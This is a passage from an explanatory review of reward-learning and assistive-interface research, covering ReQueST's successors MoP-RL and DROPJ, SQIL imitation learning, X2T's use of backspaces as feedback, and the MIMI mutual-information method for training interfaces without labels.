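Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the cost of asking. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, objected that ReQueST makes the user label every state in a trajectory. Their method, MoP-RL, shows two imagined trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. It trains the reward model on the formula

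P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

where R is the total predicted reward of a trajectory. The trajectories cost almost nothing to produce, because they are by-products of planning. The planner samples many sequences of actions, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats, which leaves a varied stock of good and bad attempts. MoP-RL then picks the pairs whose comparison should reveal most about the user's rewards.

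Liu and colleagues also said that an advantage of their method is that its questions draw on the rewards learned so far. This is a weaker contrast with ReQueST, whose queries with high and low predicted reward do the same. The bigger difference is that the MoP-RL agent acts in the real environment before its reward model is finished, with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. MoP-RL needs less real experience than earlier preference-based methods, but it gives up the separation between learning and acting that ReQueST's safety depends on.

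Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent challenge to ReQueST in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. They call it the closest method to their own and tested it on Car Racing with a real person labelling the clips. ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compose one 50-step clip. The version they judged best needed 75 clips, so the user would have waited about four hours for them, on top of 102 minutes labelling them.

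Their alternative, DROPJ, lets a person drive inside the learned simulator and takes the clips from those drives. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough. To isolate the effect of this change, Kazantzidis and colleagues kept ReQueST's form of labelling and changed only the source of the clips. The agent's average score was higher with DROPJ's clips at every number of labels, but with ten test drives per model, the difference between the best versions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Time spent on the grass did not differ. The evidence that DROPJ saves time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves performance.

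The full method also has the user compare two clips instead of labelling them, and say whether each is safe. If only one is safe, the reward model's training target is a 100 per cent preference for that clip. If both are safe, the target is a 75 per cent preference for the one the user likes better. Agents trained this way drove on the grass significantly less than agents trained on plain comparisons, though they tended to cover less road. DROPJ broke down when more than about 15 per cent of the safety answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

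A conference version of this work, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, also criticises ReQueST and its 3D successor because the finished agent can still enter unsafe states if the reward model does not capture the safety requirements. That is true, but the comparison in Car Racing exaggerates the problem. The ReQueST agent there earned 10 points for a new patch of road and lost only 1 for a step on the grass, so cutting across the grass could raise its score. A heavier penalty might have made it more cautious without asking people a new kind of question. DROPJ doesn't solve the problem of collecting recordings safely either, because its developers trained the simulator on 600 games they had played themselves, sometimes driving unsafely on purpose.

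The human drives were more varied overall, but ReQueST's search found a few kinds of situation that they missed. Kazantzidis and colleagues thought these were probably rare cases that the agent need not prioritise. The trap in Reddy's navigation task was also a rare case for an agent that started at (0, 0), but it was the one that mattered in the test. Where computing time allows, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest training first on clips from a person's drives, then running a few rounds of ReQueST to look for situations the person missed.

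## Learning from demonstrations and from a user's own signals

ReQueST requires a person to label clips. In other projects at Berkeley, Reddy and his colleagues looked for information that takes people less effort to provide, such as recordings of a task done well or the backspaces someone types after a mistake. In the last of these projects, the machine received no labels or rewards.

### Imitation with constant rewards

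The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. A network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded state, and the agent takes the predicted action without considering where it leads. If a cloned driver steers slightly wrong, it leaves the expert's path and enters states where its predictions are less reliable, so its next error tends to be larger. Eventually it drives onto the grass, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back.

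An existing remedy was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. This reward encourages the agent to return to states seen in the demonstrations. However, training the two networks against each other is difficult, especially with images.

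Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, showed that an agent can often manage without a learned reward. Reddy was the first author. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) makes three changes to a standard RL algorithm that trains on a stored memory of past experience:

- It places the demonstrations in the memory and gives every step in them a reward of 1.
- It gives everything the agent does itself a reward of 0.
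- It draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the agent's own experience.

The acknowledgements credit the film *Blade Runner*, in which artificial people have implanted memories, with inspiring the first change.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows why such crude rewards can work. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the expert stays on the road for ever, and each value is the reward for an action plus 0.9 times the value of the best next action. (SQIL uses a smoothed version of this rule.)

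| State and action | Source | Reward | Leads to | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the road, drive on | expert | 1 | road | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Edge of the grass, steer back | agent | 0 | road | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Edge of the grass, drive on | agent | 0 | deep grass | 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.3 |
| Deep grass, steer back | agent | 0 | edge of the grass | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

Both actions at the edge of the grass get a reward of 0, but steering back has the higher value because it leads to the road. Once the agent drives well, its good driving also enters the memory with a reward of 0, which lowers the average reward for expert-like driving below 1. If both halves of the batch count equally, that average cannot fall below 0.5, so steering back remains the better choice. Reddy and colleagues found that the lower average did no harm if training stopped once the error levelled off.

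According to dblp, the first version of the paper had the subtitle "Imitation Learning via Regularized Behavioral Cloning". Regularising means adding a penalty to the quantity that a network minimises. The penalty here, adapted from work by Bilal Piot and colleagues, applies to the rewards that a set of Q values implies:

R_q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[log Σ_a′ exp Q(s′, a′)]

This is the equation for Q from Reddy's model of human pilots, solved for the reward. The regularised loss is

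loss = −Σ log π(a | s) + λ · Σ R_q(s, a)²

The first sum covers the demonstrations and is ordinary behavioural cloning. The second, a penalty weighted by λ, covers both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. Because R_q depends on the next state, the penalty passes the high values of demonstrated actions back to the states that lead to them. Completing the square for the demonstrations changes their target reward from zero to a positive constant, while the target for the agent's own experience stays at zero. With γ set to 1, the result is SQIL's loss plus one extra term, the value of the starting state.

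The extra term made a difference in a version of Lunar Lander that started the craft in an unfamiliar position, where regularised cloning landed successfully in 66 per cent of attempts and SQIL in 89 per cent. The derivation explains where SQIL's rewards come from, but not why SQIL performed so much better than regularised cloning, from which Reddy and his co-authors derived it.

The team used unfamiliar starting positions in two of its seven test tasks. In Car Racing, the car began at right angles to the road. The table gives average rewards for Car Racing and success rates for Lunar Lander:

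| Method | Car Racing, usual start | Car Racing, sideways start | Lunar Lander, usual start | Lunar Lander, new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 698 | −45 | 93% | 7% |
| GAIL (corrected) | −66 | −97 | 93% | 67% |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 | 88% | 89% |
| Expert | 704 | 480 | 89% | 93% |

Cloning did as well as SQIL from the usual start, so SQIL's advantage over cloning was in recovering from unfamiliar states. SQIL also beat cloning and the corrected GAIL on the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. It roughly matched GAIL at controlling two simulated bodies, but that comparison used SQIL's best ten consecutive episodes and GAIL scores published by other researchers.

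Correcting GAIL affects how it ranks against SQIL. The original method implicitly gives zero reward after an episode ends. In Lunar Lander its other rewards were negative, so the agent was better off finishing quickly, which happens to suit a landing game. It succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts from the new start, more than SQIL, and a similar unintended bias helped it beat SQIL at Breakout. Reddy and colleagues reasonably treated this bias as hidden prior knowledge and used the corrected version for their main comparisons.

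SQIL also needed tuning. The weight on the agent's own experience was 1 in most tasks, 0.01 in Car Racing and 0.000001 in Lunar Lander. Even the Lunar Lander weight was essential, since success from the new start fell to 12 per cent without it. The team had no proof that SQIL would match the expert's behaviour given unlimited demonstrations.

In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) later gave fixed rewards a stronger theoretical basis. They showed that adding a certain penalty to inverse RL, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, turns it into ordinary RL with one fixed reward for the expert and another for the agent. In a balanced case these are +1 and −1. The derivation does not give SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 if the penalty covers the agent's own behaviour. Al-Hafez and colleagues also criticised related methods for assuming that the value after an episode ends is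 zero. SQIL assumes this too, although Reddy and his co-authors saw no sign that it hurt performance in their tasks.

Newer methods have overtaken SQIL on standard tests. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) used a single Q function to represent both the policy and an implied reward, and reported often more than threefold improvements over existing methods. The method in *RIZE* (2025) outperformed SQIL on simulated bodies when given ten demonstrations per task, and was the only one tested to reach expert level on the humanoid. Researchers still use SQIL for comparison. In *Generalize and Guide* (2026), it often finished learning sooner than the other methods, which the paper attributes to SQIL's efficient underlying RL algorithm. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of Q-learning as SQIL but corrects for influences on the expert that the recordings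 leave out.

### Backspaces as feedback

Expert demonstrations don't help when the difficulty is interpreting a user's signals. For example, someone who cannot use a keyboard might type by looking at words on a screen while software estimates the direction of their gaze from a webcam. Such software usually learns from a calibration session and then stays fixed, so it can become less accurate as the light changes or the user's head moves. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) used the person's corrections to keep updating the software. Jensen Gao led the work, which first appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

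X2T (short for "x-to-text") counts a backspace as a reward of 0 and a word that the user leaves in place as a reward of 1. A reward model learns to predict this feedback from the user's input x and the interface's choice of word u. X2T then combines the prediction with the judgement of the existing interface, π̄:

π(u | x) ∝ p(r = 1 | x, u) · π̄(u | x)

As an invented example, suppose the existing interface gives "house" a probability of 60 per cent and "horse" 40 per cent, but the reward model predicts that the user would keep "house" 20 per cent of the time and "horse" 90 per cent. X2T multiplies the two probabilities for each word, which gives 0.12 for "house" and 0.36 for "horse", so it favours "horse" by three to one.

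Twelve people, with an average age of 21, tried X2T by looking at one of eight words on a screen. Each made 250 selections with the fixed interface to provide initial training data, then 250 with each system in a balanced order. The two systems started equally accurate, but the fixed interface became less accurate while X2T stayed about the same. X2T was more accurate for ten of the twelve people, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). X2T helped least where the fixed interface already worked well.

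The participants corrected mistakes and left correct words alone in 98.6 per cent of their selections. But they had been told which word to select, and people writing freely might let some errors stand or delete correct words because they had changed their minds. X2T can tolerate some misleading feedback. When the team reversed a share of the feedback at random, X2T still beat the fixed interface unless the feedback was pure noise.

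The users also adapted to X2T. X2T performed worse when the team trained and tested it on gaze recordings from people using the fixed interface than on recordings from people using X2T. In a separate test with handwriting samples from 60 people, X2T again beat a fixed interface, and what it learned was highly specific to each writer. Among four randomly chosen writers, a model trained on one person's writing recognised between 46 and 99.5 per cent of that person's characters, but at most about 6 per cent of those from any of the others.

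The most ambitious test involved one person with a brain implant, a grid of 128 electrodes that records electrical activity from the brain's surface. X2T identified which of four on-screen buttons the person wanted 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for a fixed interface. The fixed interface never selected the top button, while X2T selected it 70.2 per cent of the times the person wanted it.

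This comparison probably overstates X2T's advantage. X2T had trained on data from two recent sessions, but the fixed interface had only older recordings, and the team did not test a freshly calibrated version. The fixed interface's score also came from replaying brain signals that the person had produced while using X2T, and the gaze study had shown that people adapt their signals to the system they are using. The researchers generated the backspaces automatically, so the experiment did not show that the participant could provide the feedback. X2T requires a separate way to signal an error, such as a button or a tube that the user sips or puffs on.

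*ASHA* (2022), led jointly by Sean Chen and Gao, extended this kind of feedback to a simulated robot arm controlled by gaze. The arm first practised tasks without a user. After each later attempt, the user pressed a button to report success or failure. Once an attempt succeeded, the system could identify the goal and work out what it should have done in the earlier failures. Twelve people flipped switches and reached for bottles more successfully with ASHA than with a fixed interface (p < 0.05). However, the designers had to supply the practice tasks and their rewards.

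For the 2023 interface that starts from old recordings, Gao and colleagues used 1,200 of Gao's own attempts to steer a point through simulated rooms by gaze. After about 30 minutes of further training, 12 other people did better with the new interface than with the one used for the recordings. People who had struggled before improved the most, while some who had already done well got slightly worse.

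### Learning without any feedback

In *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making*, a project Reddy led, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2021) learned from people's ordinary actions rather than from explicit judgements such as backspaces. They trained a program to compress images so heavily that they looked different but still led people to act as if they were seeing the originals. When people were judging a car's price, the program kept the shape and changed the colour, and when they were judging the colour, it did the opposite, using up to two to four times fewer bits than methods that did not adapt to the user.

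Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, went further still. The title refers to a thought experiment about an alien whose language, goals and reactions nobody on Earth understands. The practical counterpart is a patient with total locked-in syndrome, who may be unable to tell an interface whether it did the right thing. Reddy, again the first author, and his colleagues assumed that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive. They tried to measure this with mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another:

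I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x | y)

H(x) is the entropy of x, or the average uncertainty about its value, and H(x | y) is the uncertainty that remains once y is known. If a user gives four commands equally often, H(x) is 2 bits. The mutual information is also 2 bits if the machine's response always reveals which command the user gave, 1 bit if it only narrows the command down to two equally likely ones, and 0 bits if it reveals nothing.

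The method, called MIMI, scores an interface by the mutual information between the command x_t and the change from state s_t to state s_t+1. This score is the sum of two parts:

I(x_t; (s_t, s_t+1)) = [H(x_t) − H(x_t | s_t)] + [H(x_t | s_t) − H(x_t | s_t, s_t+1)]

The second bracket measures control, or how much the command affects what happens next. Control alone is not enough, because a keyboard with scrambled keys still gives full control. The first bracket is meant to capture intuitiveness. It is high when users' commands vary overall but are consistent in any given situation. If variety were not rewarded, an interface might score highest by being so frustrating that the user gave up and sent the same command every time.

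But H(x_t | s_t), the inconsistency this argument is about, appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. On a keyboard where every key types a different letter, the typed letter reveals the key, and the score is H(x_t) however the keys are arranged. A confused person pressing keys at random could even raise the score. A high score therefore does not guarantee an intuitive interface, and the case for MIMI depends on experiments.

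The team first calculated scores for 540,000 time steps of data from X2T, ASHA and Reddy's two 2018 studies of assisted control. The scores predicted how well people did in four of the five sets of tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. In every set, people did best with the interface that had the highest average score. Each set compared only two or three interfaces, which makes this result less impressive.

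At first the score was far too low for the shared-autonomy copilot, which often overrode pilots' commands to prevent a crash. This was because the commands then had little effect on the next moment, even though staying in the air gave the pilots more influence over where they landed. Reddy and colleagues fixed this by measuring each command's effect at the end of the game, and did the same for one of the ASHA tasks. They knew the score needed fixing because they had the true results. For a new user with unknown goals, a designer would have to know in advance whether the user's commands were about the next moment or the final outcome.

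Twelve people then used MIMI to train an interface from scratch. They steered a cursor with a mouse whose direction was off by an unknown angle. MIMI tried up to 30 angles for ten attempts each, using the scores so far to choose the next angle. In less than 30 minutes, participants were reaching the targets much faster than with random angles, and the score correlated strongly with their performance (0.87). This is better evidence than the older data, although the interface had only one adjustable number. The team estimated mutual information with a briefly trained network, which may have given higher scores to predictable commands even if the exact formula would not.

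For most participants, MIMI settled either on no rotation or on a rotation of about 180 degrees, which moves the cursor opposite to the mouse. One participant said that angles near 0 or 180 degrees were easier to control than those near 90 or 270. MIMI had no information about which direction was conventional, and it found mappings that people could learn. Participants agreed that the system improved over time (5.8 out of 7, against 3.3 for the random angles), but their sense of control did not rise significantly.

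Reddy also tested MIMI on himself, playing Lunar Lander with hand gestures in front of a webcam. After 200 games he usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The interface had learned to fire the right thruster when he touched his index finger to his thumb, but no gesture fired the left thruster alone, so he alternated between the right thruster and a gesture that fired the left thruster and the main engine together.

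This interface had eight adjustable numbers, one for each combination of four finger distances and two engine controls. The team trained no larger interface because evaluating each candidate took ten games. Connecting the 128 brain signals from the X2T experiment to two controls in the same way would take 256 numbers. MIMI would therefore need a much more efficient way to search for an interface before it could help the patients who Reddy and his co-authors thought might benefit most.
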